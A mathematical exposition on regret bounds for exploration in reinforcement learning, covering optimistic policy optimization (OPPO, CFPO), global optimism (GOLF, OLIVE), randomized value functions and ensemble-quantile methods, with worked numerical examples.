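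The same algorithm has smaller regret bounds on easier problems, and it doesn't need the difficulty of the problem as an input. If the best policy has expected return v*, the algorithm's expected regret is of order √(SAH²K·v*) up to logarithmic factors, which is an improvement when rewards are rare. If transitions and rewards are deterministic, the regret is at most of order SAH², roughly the regret from trying every action once in every state at every step.

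Zamir and colleagues remove the logarithms from the expected regret for large K, using estimates that are not always optimistic. Chen and colleagues report that the optimal rate without an initial phase is so far known only for episodic problems whose transition probabilities may differ between steps. It remains open for episodic problems with the same probabilities at every step and for discounted rewards.

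## Policies that change gradually

For a greedy learner, the policy term in the exact regret formula is at most zero, so apart from a mean-zero remainder the regret bound consists of overestimation on the learner's own path. Many practical algorithms are not greedy. Policy optimization methods, such as the PPO algorithm (proximal policy optimization) that engineers use for robots, computer games and language models, move the policy a small step at a time towards actions with higher estimates. The policy then keeps some probability on actions with lower estimates, and the policy term

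Σₕ E_π*⟨Q̂ₕ, πₕ* − π̂ₕ⟩

can be positive. Suppose Q̂ is 0.8 for the best policy's action and 0.3 for the only alternative. A learner that picks each with probability ½ has an average estimate of 0.55, so the policy term is 0.25. Larger bonuses do not remove this term, which is there even when Q̂ is exact. The proof has to show instead that its sum over all episodes grows slowly.

### Rewards that change between episodes

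One reason to accept this extra term is robustness to changing rewards. OPPO, the optimistic version of PPO by Cai and colleagues, allows an adversary to choose a new reward function at the start of each episode, knowing everything that has happened so far. The transition probabilities stay fixed. The learner sees the whole reward function, including the rewards of actions it did not take, but only after it has acted. Regret now compares the learner with the best single policy in hindsight.

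A greedy learner can do very badly here. In a problem with one state, one step and two actions, suppose the rewards alternate between (1, 0) and (0, 1) from one episode to the next. A learner that always takes the action rewarded in the last episode gets nothing after the first episode, while playing either action throughout yields a total reward of 5,000 in 10,000 episodes. Choosing the action with the higher total past reward does not help either. If the adversary starts with (½, 0) and then alternates between (0, 1) and (1, 0), that action always gives no reward in the next episode.

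OPPO shifts its action probabilities only slightly after each episode. With the step size derived below, its policy in the alternating example stays within 0.3 percentage points of 50:50, and it loses about 15 over the 10,000 episodes.

### The update and its descent lemma

After episode k, the learner knows that episode's rewards and computes an optimistic estimate Q̂ᵏ for the policy it has just played. It then sets

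πₕᵏ⁺¹(a|s) ∝ πₕᵏ(a|s) · exp( α·Q̂ₕᵏ(s,a) ),

where ∝ means that the learner rescales the right side so that the probabilities sum to 1. The first policy is uniform. In each state, the new policy maximises

⟨Q̂ₕᵏ, π⟩ − KL(π‖πₕᵏ)/α, with KL(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a)·log( p(a)/q(a) ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. A large α makes the policy nearly greedy, and a small α keeps it close to the previous policy.

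If two actions have estimated values of 0.8 and 0.3, the policy chooses each with probability 0.5, and α = 0.1, then the update multiplies the odds of the better action by e^(0.1·0.5) = 1.051. Its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.5125, and the policy term falls from 0.25 to 0.244.

The bound on the policy term comes from a standard lemma about such updates, which belong to a family of methods called mirror descent. Let p be the current distribution over actions in some state, p′ the updated one and p* any other. If Q̂ lies between 0 and H, then

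⟨Q̂, p* − p⟩ ≤ αH²/2 + [ KL(p*‖p) − KL(p*‖p′) ] / α.

So if the current policy does much worse than p* on the estimates, the update must bring it closer to p*. In the example, the divergence from the policy that always takes the better action falls from 0.6931 to 0.6685. With H = 1, the right side is 0.05 + 0.247 = 0.297, which is above 0.25.

To prove the lemma, take logarithms in the update. This gives αQ̂(a) = log p′(a) − log p(a) + c, where the constant c is the same for all actions and so cancels in any difference between two distributions. Hence

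α⟨Q̂, p* − p′⟩ = KL(p*‖p) − KL(p*‖p′) − KL(p′‖p).

The lemma has p instead of p′ on the left. Let x be the sum of |p′(a) − p(a)| over all actions. Replacing p′ with p adds at most αHx, and Pinsker's inequality gives KL(p′‖p) ≥ x²/2. Since αHx − x²/2 never exceeds α²H²/2, dividing by α completes the proof.

### Adding up the policy term

When we add the lemma over all episodes, each divergence after an update cancels against the one before the next update. Only the first and the last remain. The first is at most log A, because the initial policy is uniform, and the last is at least zero. In every state and at every step, therefore,

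Σₖ ⟨Q̂ₕᵏ, πₕ* − πₕᵏ⟩ ≤ αH²K/2 + (log A)/α.

The regret formula takes the expectation of this sum over the states that the best policy visits. The divergences still cancel because the best policy and its state distribution stay the same in every episode. If the expectation were over the learner's state distribution instead, the weights would change between episodes and the cancellation would fail.

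Over H steps, the policy term is at most αH³K/2 + H(log A)/α. The two parts are equal when α = √(2·log A/(H²K)), and the bound is then

H²·√( 2K·log A ).

For 5 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, α is about 0.00018 and the bound is about 179,000, or 0.18 per episode. Because α is so small, an action whose estimate is 1 higher than another action's needs about 25,700 episodes to become 100 times as likely as the other.

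### OPPO's regret bound

In a linear mixture model, OPPO's bonus gives −2Γ ≤ ι ≤ 0. This does not make Q̂ an upper bound on Q*, but it does make the best-path error at most zero, and the elliptical potential lemma bounds the own-path error by order dH²√K. With T = HK for the total number of steps, Cai and colleagues state the result as regret of order

√(d²H³T) = dH²√K,

up to logarithms. The policy term fits within this bound unless the number of actions is exponentially large in d².

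UCRL-VTR, a greedy algorithm, has the same regret rate as OPPO when rewards are fixed, so gradual updates do not worsen the guarantee. They would worsen it if the learner knew the transition probabilities. A greedy learner with exact Q-functions and fixed rewards reaches the best policy within H episodes, so its total regret is at most H², whereas OPPO's bound still grows like √K. When the learner has to estimate the transitions, no algorithm can have a worst-case regret below order √K. Zhong and Zhang report that a later algorithm with weighted regression achieves d√(H³K) in OPPO's setting, which matches the lower bound.

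OPPO's bound is weak for tabular problems. A tabular problem is a mixture model with one feature for each combination of state, action and next state, so 20 states and 5 actions give d = 2,000. With 10 steps, OPPO's rate is about 630 times that of MVP, although MVP's guarantee does not cover adversarial rewards.

### A policy that depends on all past estimates

The first version of Cai and colleagues' paper had a covering-number problem, which they fixed by switching to a mixture model, where the proof needs no cover. This left open whether optimistic PPO works in the linear MDPs of the previous sections, where features describe only the state and action.

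In a linear MDP, the confidence bound has to hold for every function that V̂ₕ₊₁ could be. For a greedy learner, a list that covers all possible Q̂ is enough, and the logarithm of its length is of order d². If V̂ = ⟨Q̂, π⟩, the list must also cover every policy the learner could hold. OPPO's policy after k updates is

πₕᵏ⁺¹(a|s) ∝ exp( α·[ Q̂ₕ¹(s,a) + … + Q̂ₕᵏ(s,a) ] ),

which depends on k separate estimates.

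Because the estimates are clipped, d numbers are not enough to describe their sum, as they would be if the estimates were linear in the features. With a single feature x, the functions 2x and 4x add up to 6x, but min{2x, 1} + min{4x, 1} has bends at ¼ and ½. A sum of k clipped functions can have k bends, and the bonuses from different episodes do not combine into a single bonus. The logarithm of the covering number therefore grows like kd². After K updates, the noise factor β is of order dH√K, and the regret bound becomes d^(3/2)H²K, which exceeds the trivial bound HK.

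### Updating in batches

Zhong and Zhang solve this by updating the policy only once every B episodes, in an algorithm called OPPO+. The policy then depends on at most K/B estimates, which reduces the bound on overestimation to order d^(3/2)H²K/√B. But longer batches increase the policy term. Each update now has to serve for B episodes, and the sum over updates gives H²√(2BK·log A). Ignoring logarithms, the two bounds are equal at B = √(d³K), where both are of order

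d^(3/4)·H²·K^(3/4).

For d = 10 and a million episodes, a batch lasts about 31,600 episodes and the policy changes only about 32 times. Halving the average loss takes 16 times as many episodes under this bound, compared with four times under a √K rate. For d = H = 10, the bound falls below HK only after ten million episodes, even ignoring constant factors.

If the learner evaluated its policy using only the rewards from the first episode of each batch, the adversary could set those rewards to zero and choose the others freely. OPPO+ therefore uses the average reward over the previous batch, so its policy is always one batch out of date. Because each update changes the policy only slightly, this delay adds at most about αH³K to the regret, which is the same order as the policy term.

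### Doing without clipping

The regret returns to order √K if the sum of past estimates has a short description, which requires removing the clipping. *Warm-up Free Policy Optimization* (Cassel and Rosenberg, 2024) explains that this is possible in the tabular case because the observed frequencies are probabilities. Regression weights, however, can be negative, and their absolute values can sum to more than 1, so errors may grow exponentially with H. Without clipping, large bonuses at later steps also inflate V̂ₕ₊₁, which then requires a larger bonus at step h.

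One solution is to make the bonuses small before policy optimization starts. *Rate-Optimal Policy Optimization for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Sherman, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) does this with a warm-up phase in which the learner explores without using rewards. This gives the learner a set of well-explored states for each step, such that no policy reaches a state outside the set at that step with probability above a chosen ε. The learner then replaces the estimates outside the set with zero, which is the most optimistic value possible because the algorithm minimises losses instead of maximising rewards. The remaining estimates stay bounded without clipping, and the regret is of order √(d⁴H⁷K).

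The warm-up needs many episodes, on the order of d⁴H⁵/ε times the seventh power of a logarithm. For d = H = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 10¹¹ episodes before the logarithmic factor. Cassel and Rosenberg also object that it runs a separate algorithm for each step, so each algorithm uses only one in H of the samples, and that it wastes effort by ignoring rewards. Suppose the first action leads to one of two separate processes, A or B. In the first half of the episode, A incurs a loss of 1 at every step and B incurs none. A can never be better than B, whatever happens in the second half, but the warm-up still explores A fully.

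Their own algorithm, CFPO, needs no warm-up. It multiplies the features by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks where data are scarce:

φ̄ = φ · σ( log K − b·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where b is a constant. In a run of a million episodes, log K is 13.8. If b times the width is 5, the factor is 0.9998 and the features hardly change. If it is 20, the factor is 0.002 and the features almost vanish.

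Shrinking the features multiplies both the losses and the transition probabilities by the same factor, as if the episode could end early, with no further loss, wherever the learner knows little. Every policy does at least as well in this contracted process as in the real one, so the contraction is optimistic, like the imaginary high-reward state of Moulin and colleagues. On the good event, the contraction also keeps the absolute value of every estimate below 2H, so CFPO does not need to clip its estimates.

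CFPO changes the contraction factors and the bonus matrix only when the determinant of the data matrix for some step has doubled. Between these changes, the estimates from m episodes add up to φ̄ᵀ(sum of the weights) minus m times one fixed bonus. The bonus is subtracted because these are losses. A vector, a matrix and the number m are enough to describe the sum, however large m is.

Contraction introduces an error proportional to the difference between φ and φ̄. Cassel and Rosenberg bound this difference by the squared width, whose sum along the learner's path grows like log K. They have no such bound along the best policy's path, where the learner may lack data, so they compare φ̄ with the true features φ only along the learner's path. They evaluate the best policy in the contracted process, where its loss is no higher, and show that the prediction error relative to that process never has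 the wrong sign.

The regret is of order √(d³H⁴K), the same rate as LSVI-UCB, plus a policy term of order √(dH⁵K·log A). The policy term is larger than OPPO's by a factor of √(dH) because CFPO resets the policy to uniform whenever the bonus matrix changes, and each reset restarts the sum of divergences. The result holds when rewards are adversarial and the learner sees them in full, and when rewards come from a fixed distribution and the learner sees only those it collects.

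### An explicit policy

In all these algorithms, the learner works out its policy from accumulated value estimates whenever it acts. Practical algorithms instead store the policy in its own set of parameters, called the actor, and keep a separate value estimate, called the critic. Lin, Asad and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Actor-Critic with Parametric Policies for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, prove guarantees for an algorithm of this kind. Its actor is log-linear:

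πₕ(a|s) ∝ exp( x(s,a)ᵀθₕ ),

where x(s,a) is a vector of dₓ policy features, which may differ from φ.

The ideal update would add αQ̂ to the exponent xᵀθ, but the result need not be linear in x. The learner therefore fits new parameters θ to it by least squares, using a small set of state-action pairs whose features cover all directions. It can choose these pairs before learning starts, and with dₓ = 10, at most 55 are needed. After the fit, the learner can discard Q̂. The covering number of the policies then depends on only dₓ parameters per step, however many updates have taken place, so the algorithm needs neither batches nor a warm-up, and it can keep clipping its estimates.

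The fit adds its own error to the descent lemma. Lin and colleagues bound this error in terms of how well the features fit the target. Suppose some linear function of x comes within e of Q̂ everywhere and the least-squares fit is exact. Their bound then implies an extra loss of at most 2H(1+√dₓ)·e per episode, for the best choice of pairs. For H = dₓ = 10 and e = 0.01, this is about 0.83, where the largest possible reward is 10. Running more episodes does not reduce this loss. Using φ for the policy features does not remove it, because clipping makes Q̂ non-linear.

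### A critic trained with noise

The critic gets its optimism from random noise instead of a computed bonus. It minimises the usual ridge regression loss ℓ by gradient descent and adds normal noise ν to every step:

w ← w − η∇ℓ(w) + √(ητ)·ν.

Here η is the step size and the temperature τ sets the amount of noise. This method, Langevin Monte Carlo, draws approximate samples from a distribution of plausible weights. After many small steps, φᵀw varies around the regression estimate φᵀŵ with a standard deviation of √(τ/2) times the width √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). This variation is therefore largest where a bonus would be largest.

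A single sample exceeds the required value at a given state and action only with some constant probability. The learner therefore draws M independent samples and uses the highest estimate. If the probability is 0.16 per sample, 27 samples are enough to raise it above 0.99. To cover all states and actions at once, M has to grow in proportion to d, up to logarithms. Lin and colleagues then prove that, with probability at least 1−δ,

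−β_L·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) ≤ ιₕ ≤ 0

at every state, action, step and episode. The model prediction error thus satisfies the same kind of two-sided bound as with a bonus, and the rest of the regret proof carries over. The price is a larger constant. When each policy is evaluated on fresh data, β_L is of order d^(3/2)H, compared with dH for a bonus.

With fresh data, the learner runs many episodes with each policy and discards them after the update. Each policy is fixed before its data are collected, so the cover has to include only the possible Q̂. This method takes order d⁴H⁸/ε⁴ episodes to find an ε-optimal policy. If the learner instead reuses all past data, it takes order (d⁴ + d²dₓ)H⁴/ε² episodes, apart from a logarithmic term in the number of actions. For d = dₓ = H = 10 and ε = 1, this is 1.1·10⁸ episodes, compared with 10¹² with fresh data, ignoring constants and logarithms. In both results,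 the error from fitting the policy adds to ε.

The table compares the regret rates, omitting logarithms and lower-order terms. The last row converts the result for reused data into regret.

| Algorithm | Model | How it limits the policy class | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPPO | Linear mixture | Not needed | √(d²H⁴K) |
| OPPO+ | Linear MDP | Few updates | d^(3/4)·H²·K^(3/4) |
| Sherman and colleagues | Linear MDP | Warm-up | √(d⁴H⁷K) |
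| CFPO | Linear MDP | Contracted features | √(d³H⁴K) |
| Lin and colleagues | Linear MDP | Explicit policy | √((d⁴+d²dₓ)H⁴K) + fitting error |

The explicit policy does not have the best rate, but it requires little computation. Choosing the actions for an episode takes order dₓHA operations, compared with d²HA for CFPO. An earlier optimistic algorithm has to re-evaluate all its clipped estimates, which takes order d²HA/ε² operations.

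### Experiments with the explicit policy

Lin and colleagues first tested the algorithm on two small, approximately linear problems, running each method for 600 episodes with 20 random seeds. They compared it with a version that keeps all past Q-functions and with a value-based algorithm that uses the same Langevin noise. On a randomly generated process with 15 states and 5 actions, the explicit policy improved slightly more slowly at first than the version with stored Q-functions but caught up within about 100 episodes. The value-based algorithm levelled off at a much lower return. The other problem was Deep Sea, a 10 × 10 grid in which the learner moves down one row per step and must keep moving right, despite a small penalty for doing so, to reach a reward of 1 in the corner. All three methods had similar returns there, with largely overlapping 95 per cent confidence intervals.

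On a 15 × 15 version of Deep Sea, removing the noise lowered the average return when there were few features. The main comparisons used a single critic sample, although the proof requires the number of samples to grow with d. Returns in Deep Sea changed little with more samples. The experiments therefore support the method but do not test the condition that guarantees ι ≤ 0.

For Atari video games, the team used neural networks instead of linear functions, recent experience instead of the chosen set of state-action pairs, and the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient steps. They again used one critic sample. Over ten million time steps and five runs per game, the algorithm performed about as well as PPO or better. In a separate comparison with reused data, it matched or exceeded DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning, in most of the games tested.

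The comparison somewhat favours the new algorithm, whose policy step size, noise temperature and an optimiser setting were each tuned over three values, while PPO and DQN ran with recommended or default settings. The comparison is also weak evidence for exploration through noise, because the noise was so small. The temperatures tried were between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹². At the listed step size of 0.0003, the noise formula above gives a standard deviation of at most about 2·10⁻⁸ per weight at each step, far smaller than the step size.

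## Optimism without a bonus for every state and action

The critic trained with Langevin noise needs no computed bonus, but its proof still shows that the estimates are optimistic at every state and action. A regret bound for a greedy learner requires only an overestimate of the starting state's value. A learner can get this overestimate by searching a set of plausible models or Q-functions for the highest starting value, by adding random noise to its estimates, or by taking an extreme member of an ensemble.

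### Optimistic models and bonuses

For each state and action, UCRL2 keeps every vector of transition probabilities P̃ whose absolute differences from the observed frequencies P̂ add up to at most ε, which is of order √(S/n) after n visits. It then searches for the model within these sets and the policy that together give the highest value. If the sets contain the true probabilities, the search includes the true process with its best policy, so the highest value found is at least V₁*, and proving this requires no induction over steps.

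A joint search over models and policies looks harder than value iteration with a bonus. Neu and Pike-Burke (2020), in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two solve the same problem. They describe a policy by the probability q(s,a) of visiting each state and action at each step. The constraint linking one step to the next contains the product of P̃ and q, so the problem is not convex. If a single variable, J(s,a,s′) = P̃(s′|s,a)·q(s,a), replaces the product, the problem becomes convex and has the same optimal value as its dual, which is to minimise V₁(s₁) subject to

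Vₕ(s) ≥ rₕ(s,a) + (P̂ₕVₕ₊₁)(s,a) + Γₕ(s,a) for every state and action,

where Γₕ(s,a) is the largest value of (P̃ₕ − P̂ₕ)Vₕ₊₁ over the allowed P̃. Backward value iteration with Γ as the bonus solves this dual.

Suppose an action has led equally often to two states, which the learner values at 0 and 1, and ε is 0.2. The most favourable P̃ moves 0.1 of probability from the worse state to the better one, so the bonus is 0.1. With this exact bonus, the estimates need no clipping because they are the values of a policy in a possible process, which cannot exceed H − h + 1. The learner can also use a simpler upper bound on Γ, such as ε times the range of V̂ₕ₊₁ (0.2 in this example), but then it has to clip the estimates.

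The choice of distance determines the bonus. The table gives three cases, omitting constants and logarithms. Here m is the largest number of next states that any action can lead to.

| Distance between P̃ and P̂ | Limit ε | Simplified bonus | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences (UCRL2) | √(S/n) | ε · range of V̂ | H²S√(AK) |
| Largest squared difference divided by P̂ (UCRL2B) | 1/n | Σ √(εP̂)·\|V̂ − P̂V̂\| | √(SmAH³K) |
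| Sum of squared differences divided by P̂ (χ²) | S/n | √(ε · variance of V̂) | S√(AH³K) |

Even the better rates exceed the optimal √(SAH³K) by a factor of up to √S. Neu and Pike-Burke suspect that removing this factor requires sets that constrain several states and actions jointly.

They show that this works in linear MDPs. Setting a separate limit for each state and action recovers LSVI-UCB. Setting a single limit on all the parameters for an action at a given step gives an algorithm called ELEANOR, whose regret is of order dH²√K, a factor of √d smaller than that of LSVI-UCB. But ELEANOR has to maximise a convex function over a convex set, which is intractable in general.

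### GOLF

The same idea works without a model. Suppose the learner has a class of candidate Q-functions, such as all the functions a certain neural network can represent. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi (2021), in *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, introduced an algorithm for this setting called GOLF, for "global optimism based on local fitting". They assume that the total reward in an episode is at most 1. A candidate f consists of one function fₕ for each step, and all candidates remain in play at first. In each episode, the learner

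1. picks the remaining candidate with the highest starting value, maxₐ f₁(s₁,a);
2. plays the greedy policy for that candidate and stores the transitions;
3. recomputes the set of remaining candidates from all the data so far.

A candidate f stays in the set if, at every step h,

Σ [ fₕ(s,a) − r − maxₐ′ fₕ₊₁(s′,a′) ]² ≤ min over g of Σ [ g(s,a) − r − maxₐ′ fₕ₊₁(s′,a′) ]² + β.

The sums run over the stored transitions at step h, and g ranges over the candidates for that step. The function fₕ passes the test if it predicts its own targets almost as well as the best function in the class.

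The comparison with g removes the effect of random transitions. Suppose an action has led 50 times to a state whose value under f is 0 and 50 times to a state whose value is 1. The correct prediction, 0.5, has a total squared error of 100 · 0.25 = 25, and no constant does better. A prediction of 0.8 has a total squared error of 34, which is 9 more. With β = 4, the learner keeps only predictions between 0.3 and 0.7. In general, the learner keeps a prediction that is off by x after n such visits only if nx² ≤ β, so the largest permitted error shrinks like 1/√n, as a bonus would.

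GOLF requires the class to contain Q* and to be complete, meaning that rₕ + Pₕ maxₐ fₕ₊₁ belongs to the class at step h for every candidate f. Completeness ensures that the best g comes close to the true expected target. The learner never adds a bonus to f, so the class doesn't have to contain functions that include a bonus.

Q* predicts its own targets correctly on average, so another function can fit them better only by fitting noise. If β is of order log(N·KH/δ), where N is the number of candidates (or a covering number), Q* passes every test with probability at least 1−δ. The chosen candidate then has a starting value of at least V₁*. As before, the learner's loss is therefore at most −Σₕ E_π̂[ιₕ], where ι is now defined with f in place of Q̂. At individual states, ι can be positive or negative.

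The passed tests also limit this sum. At each step, they imply that the squares of the chosen candidate's average errors on the paths of all earlier policies add up to at most order β. The candidate can still be badly wrong on its own path if that path differs from all earlier ones. The Bellman eluder dimension limits how often this can happen.

A probability distribution over states and actions is ε-independent of a list of such distributions if, for some candidate, the squared averages of ι on the list sum to at most ε², while its average on the new distribution has absolute value greater than ε. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which each distribution is ε′-independent of those before it, with the same ε′ ≥ ε throughout, maximized over steps. It extends linear independence, and for d linear features it is of order d, up to logarithmic factors.

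If the dimension is D, the average errors of the chosen candidates on their own paths add up to at most order √(DβK) at each step. This result does the job of the elliptical potential lemma, and it gives regret of order

H·√(DβK).

For a million candidates, D = H = 10 and δ = 0.05, β is about 29 without its constant. The bound then falls below K, the largest possible loss, after about 29,000 episodes. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 0.7 to β, and the number of states does not appear in the bound. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi show that problems with a low Bellman eluder dimension include nearly all those for which data-efficient learning was known to be possible.

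GOLF is harder to compute than value iteration. In value iteration, the learner fixes V̂ₕ₊₁ and then computes Q̂ₕ, but GOLF has to search over whole sequences f₁, …, f_H, because changing fₕ₊₁ to raise the starting value also changes the targets that fₕ must fit. Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi note that no efficient method exists for this search in general.

OLIVE, an algorithm from 2017, makes the same optimistic choice but does not need completeness. It averages the signed error fₕ − r − maxₐ′ fₕ₊₁ over fresh data, which cancels the noise, instead of using the squared error. If the chosen candidate's average errors under its own policy are small, the learner stops and outputs that policy. Otherwise, the learner picks a step where the average error is large and discards every candidate with a substantial average error there. Q* has zero average error under any policy, so the learner keeps it. The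 learner can pick each step at most D times, so OLIVE finishes within DH + 1 rounds.

OLIVE needs on the order of H³D²·log N/ε² episodes to find an ε-optimal policy, compared with H²D·log N/ε² for GOLF, which is 100 times as many when D = H = 10. OLIVE also has no regret guarantee of order √K, and computing its optimistic choice is NP-hard in the worst case.

### Local and global optimism

Golowich and Moitra (2024) distinguish local optimism, which adds a bonus at each state, from global optimism, the approach of GOLF and OLIVE, in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*. Under linear Bellman completeness, the usual bonus can break the linearity that regression relies on, as in the earlier example with states x, y and z. GOLF's candidates are plain linear functions, so it still learns from a polynomial number of episodes. However,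 Golowich and Moitra think its non-convex search is unlikely to have an efficient solution.

They rescue local optimism with a different bonus. Let w be a random normal vector with mean zero and covariance Λ⁻¹, and set

F(s) = E_w[ maxₐ φ(s,a)ᵀw ].

For any fixed w, maxₐ φ(s,a)ᵀw is the value function of a linear Q-function, so its expectation at the next state is linear by assumption. This remains true after averaging over w. With two actions, F is about 0.4 times the width at the difference between their features. With one action, F is zero, because the bonus only has to compensate for choosing the wrong action in s. In the earlier example, x, y and z have one action each, so the bonuses that caused the problem are zero.

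Clipping also breaks linearity, and without it the bonuses would have to grow exponentially with H. Golowich and Moitra construct a truncated bonus that stays linear after averaging over next states. Their algorithm, PSDP-UCB, needs (HdA/ε)^O(A) episodes and similar computing time. For a fixed number of actions this is polynomial, which no earlier algorithm had achieved in this setting. But if the exponent were exactly A, the algorithm would need 4 million episodes for two actions and 3·10¹⁸ for five, with H = d = 10 and ε = 0.1. Golowich and Moitra leave open whether polynomial dependence on A is possible.

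### Random noise

Randomised least-squares value iteration, or RLSVI, avoids both the search and the bonus. In the tabular case, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out, it resembles UCBVI with random noise in place of the bonus:

Q̂ₕ = r̂ₕ + P̂ₕV̂ₕ₊₁ + wₕ, where wₕ is normal with mean zero and variance b/(n+1).

Here r̂ₕ is the average observed reward and b sets the amount of noise. The learner draws new noise before each episode and then acts greedily. To generate the noise without counting visits, it can add independent noise of variance b to every stored reward, plus one random starting value for each Q-value, and fit the Q-function to these altered data. Averaging the n+1 noise terms gives the variance b/(n+1). The same method works with a neural network.

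Noise prevents a learner from getting stuck permanently. In the earlier example, the unlucky learner without a bonus values R at 0.4 and L at 0.5, and never takes R again. If both estimates had independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would take R in 24 per cent of episodes. Even after the noise on L had disappeared, it would still take R in 16 per cent.

Russo (2019), in *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, proves that V̂₁(s₁) is at least V₁*(s₁) with probability at least 0.159 in each episode, unless the data are unusually misleading. Suppose √e bounds the error in predicting V* at each state and action, and let p be the probability that the best policy reaches a given state at a given step in the estimated process. Before the noise, the estimated value of the best policy falls short by at most

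Σ p·√e ≤ √( HS · Σ p²e ),

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality over the HS pairs of step and state. The noise adds Σ p·w. Russo gives each w a variance of HS·e, so this sum has exactly the standard deviation on the right. It covers the largest possible shortfall whenever it is at least one standard deviation above its mean, which has probability 0.159. The greedy policy is worth at least as much in the noisy process, so V̂₁ is then optimistic too.

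A constant chance suffices because the learner cannot be far too low on average unless its estimates vary widely. Let V̄ be the average of V̂₁ over the noise, and suppose V₁* is higher by x. Then V̂₁ exceeds its own average by at least x with probability at least 0.159, and Markov's inequality gives

x ≤ 6.31 · E[ max(V̂₁ − V̄, 0) ].

For a normal estimate with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expectation on the right is 0.04, so x is at most 0.25. Russo then bounds this variation by two errors in evaluating the policy the learner plays, one under the noise that selected the policy and one under a second, independent draw of the noise. Both errors shrink with more data on the learner's own path, but the regret bound multiplies them by about 7.3 and 6.3, whereas an optimistic learner's bound includes its own-path error only once.

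### Reducing the cost of noise

The larger loss in Russo's bound comes from the amount of noise. The estimation errors may all have the same sign, while independent noise terms partly cancel. To offset the errors, each noise term needs a standard deviation √(HS) times the confidence bound, which is about 14 times for 20 states and 10 steps.

*Near-Optimal Randomized Exploration for Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2021) removes the cancellation by drawing a single random number z per episode and adding σₕ(s,a)·z to every estimate, where σₕ shrinks with the number of visits. If z is high, all estimates rise together. This makes the estimates optimistic at all states and steps at once with constant probability, and pessimistic with constant probability. The proof needs both because it tracks the absolute value of the error. Ordinary clipping would break the guarantee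 of pessimism, so the paper clips V̂ₕ to between −2(H−h+1) and 2(H−h+1).

The table gives regret rates without logarithms or lower-order terms, and its last column compares each rate with the best one for S = 20 and H = 10. *Improved Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (2020) analyses the clipped version of RLSVI.

| Algorithm | Regret | Relative size |
|---|---|---|
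| RLSVI, Russo | H³S^(3/2)·√(AK) | 632 |
| Clipped RLSVI | H^(5/2)·S·√(AK) | 45 |
| Single random number, Hoeffding-sized noise | H²√(SAK) | 3.2 |
| Single random number, Bernstein-sized noise | √(SAH³K) | 1 |

In the tabular setting, noise can match the optimal rate for large K, but a gap remains with linear features. The regret bound in *Frequentist Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration* (2019) has an extra factor of √(dH) compared with an optimistic method, and the paper calls it a fundamental question whether such a loss is avoidable. For linear bandits, *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* (2025) splits the regret into two parts. The first is the usual regret of an optimistic algorithm, which the elliptical potential lemma controls, and the second is the sum of the sizes of the distributions from which the learner samples its parameters.

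A learner can make optimism nearly certain by taking the best of several draws, as with the Langevin critic. *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Pacchiano, Ball and colleagues, 2021) uses noise with a standard deviation of twice the confidence bound, so a draw exceeds the true reward with probability at least 1/10. *OPSRL-SSP* (2026) applies the idea to shortest-path problems by sampling several transition models and, for each action, planning with the one that predicts the lowest future cost.

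The number of draws required depends on where the proof needs optimism. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2024) requires only that the best of its draws cover the error in the best policy's total reward. This is one condition per episode, while Lin and colleagues need optimism at every state and action. If each draw meets the condition with probability 0.16, 97 draws are enough to meet it in every one of a million episodes with probability 0.95.

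More optimism is not always better in practice. Pacchiano and colleagues found that with neural networks, errors in the learned models were a bigger problem than a lack of optimism. A learner that always uses the most favourable model can end up exploiting the least accurate one, and the experience it collects is then useless or even harmful.

### A quantile of an ensemble

Practitioners often train several value functions and use their disagreement to guide exploration. Cassel and Rosenberg (2026), in *Quantile of Means*, prove that a tabular method of this kind achieves an optimal regret rate without adding a bonus or noise. They work with costs instead of rewards, so an optimistic estimate is one that is too low.

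At each state, action and step, the learner deals its observations into B batches in turn, like cards. Batch b gives the estimate

Q̂ᵇ = ( sum of cost + V̂ₕ₊₁(s′) over the batch ) / ( size of the batch + 1 ).

The learner sorts the B estimates, takes the one at position B/65 from the bottom (rounded up), and acts greedily on it. All batches use the same V̂ₕ₊₁.

Without the extra 1 in the denominator, the average could exceed the mean almost every time. Suppose a cost is 1 with probability 0.99 and otherwise 0. A single observation exceeds the mean of 0.99 in 99 per cent of cases, but the extra 1 halves it, which always puts it below the mean. An inequality that Uriel Feige proved in 2004 shows that, for any non-negative independent observations with the same mean, this shrunken average is below the mean with probability at least 1/13. On average, at least B/13 batches therefore give estimates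 below the mean, and the quantile rule needs only B/65. The probability of getting fewer than B/65 is at most exp(−B/26), so B = 26·log(5SAHK/δ) is enough. For 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, there are 659 batches, and the learner uses the eleventh-lowest estimate.

For optimism, the good event requires the quantile rule to give at most the true expected cost when it is applied to V* and the best action. The earlier induction with V* then works with every inequality reversed, because raising V̂ₕ₊₁ never lowers the quantile. If V̂ₕ₊₁ ≤ Vₕ₊₁*, then

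V̂ₕ(s) ≤ quantile with V̂ₕ₊₁ ≤ quantile with Vₕ₊₁* ≤ Vₕ*(s),

where both quantiles are for the best action. Unlike a variance-based bonus, the quantile rule needs no extra term to stay monotone.

The method also adapts to the variance without estimating it, because batch averages spread out more when outcomes vary more. With probability at least 1−δ, the regret is at most

22κ·√( min{ 𝒬*, HV₁* }·HSAK ) + 1,924·κ³·H³S²A, with κ = log(20HS²AK/δ).

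𝒬* is the total, over all steps, of the largest variance of the sum of the cost and V* at the next state. Since HV₁* is at most H², the leading term is at most of order √(SAH³K), up to logarithmic factors.

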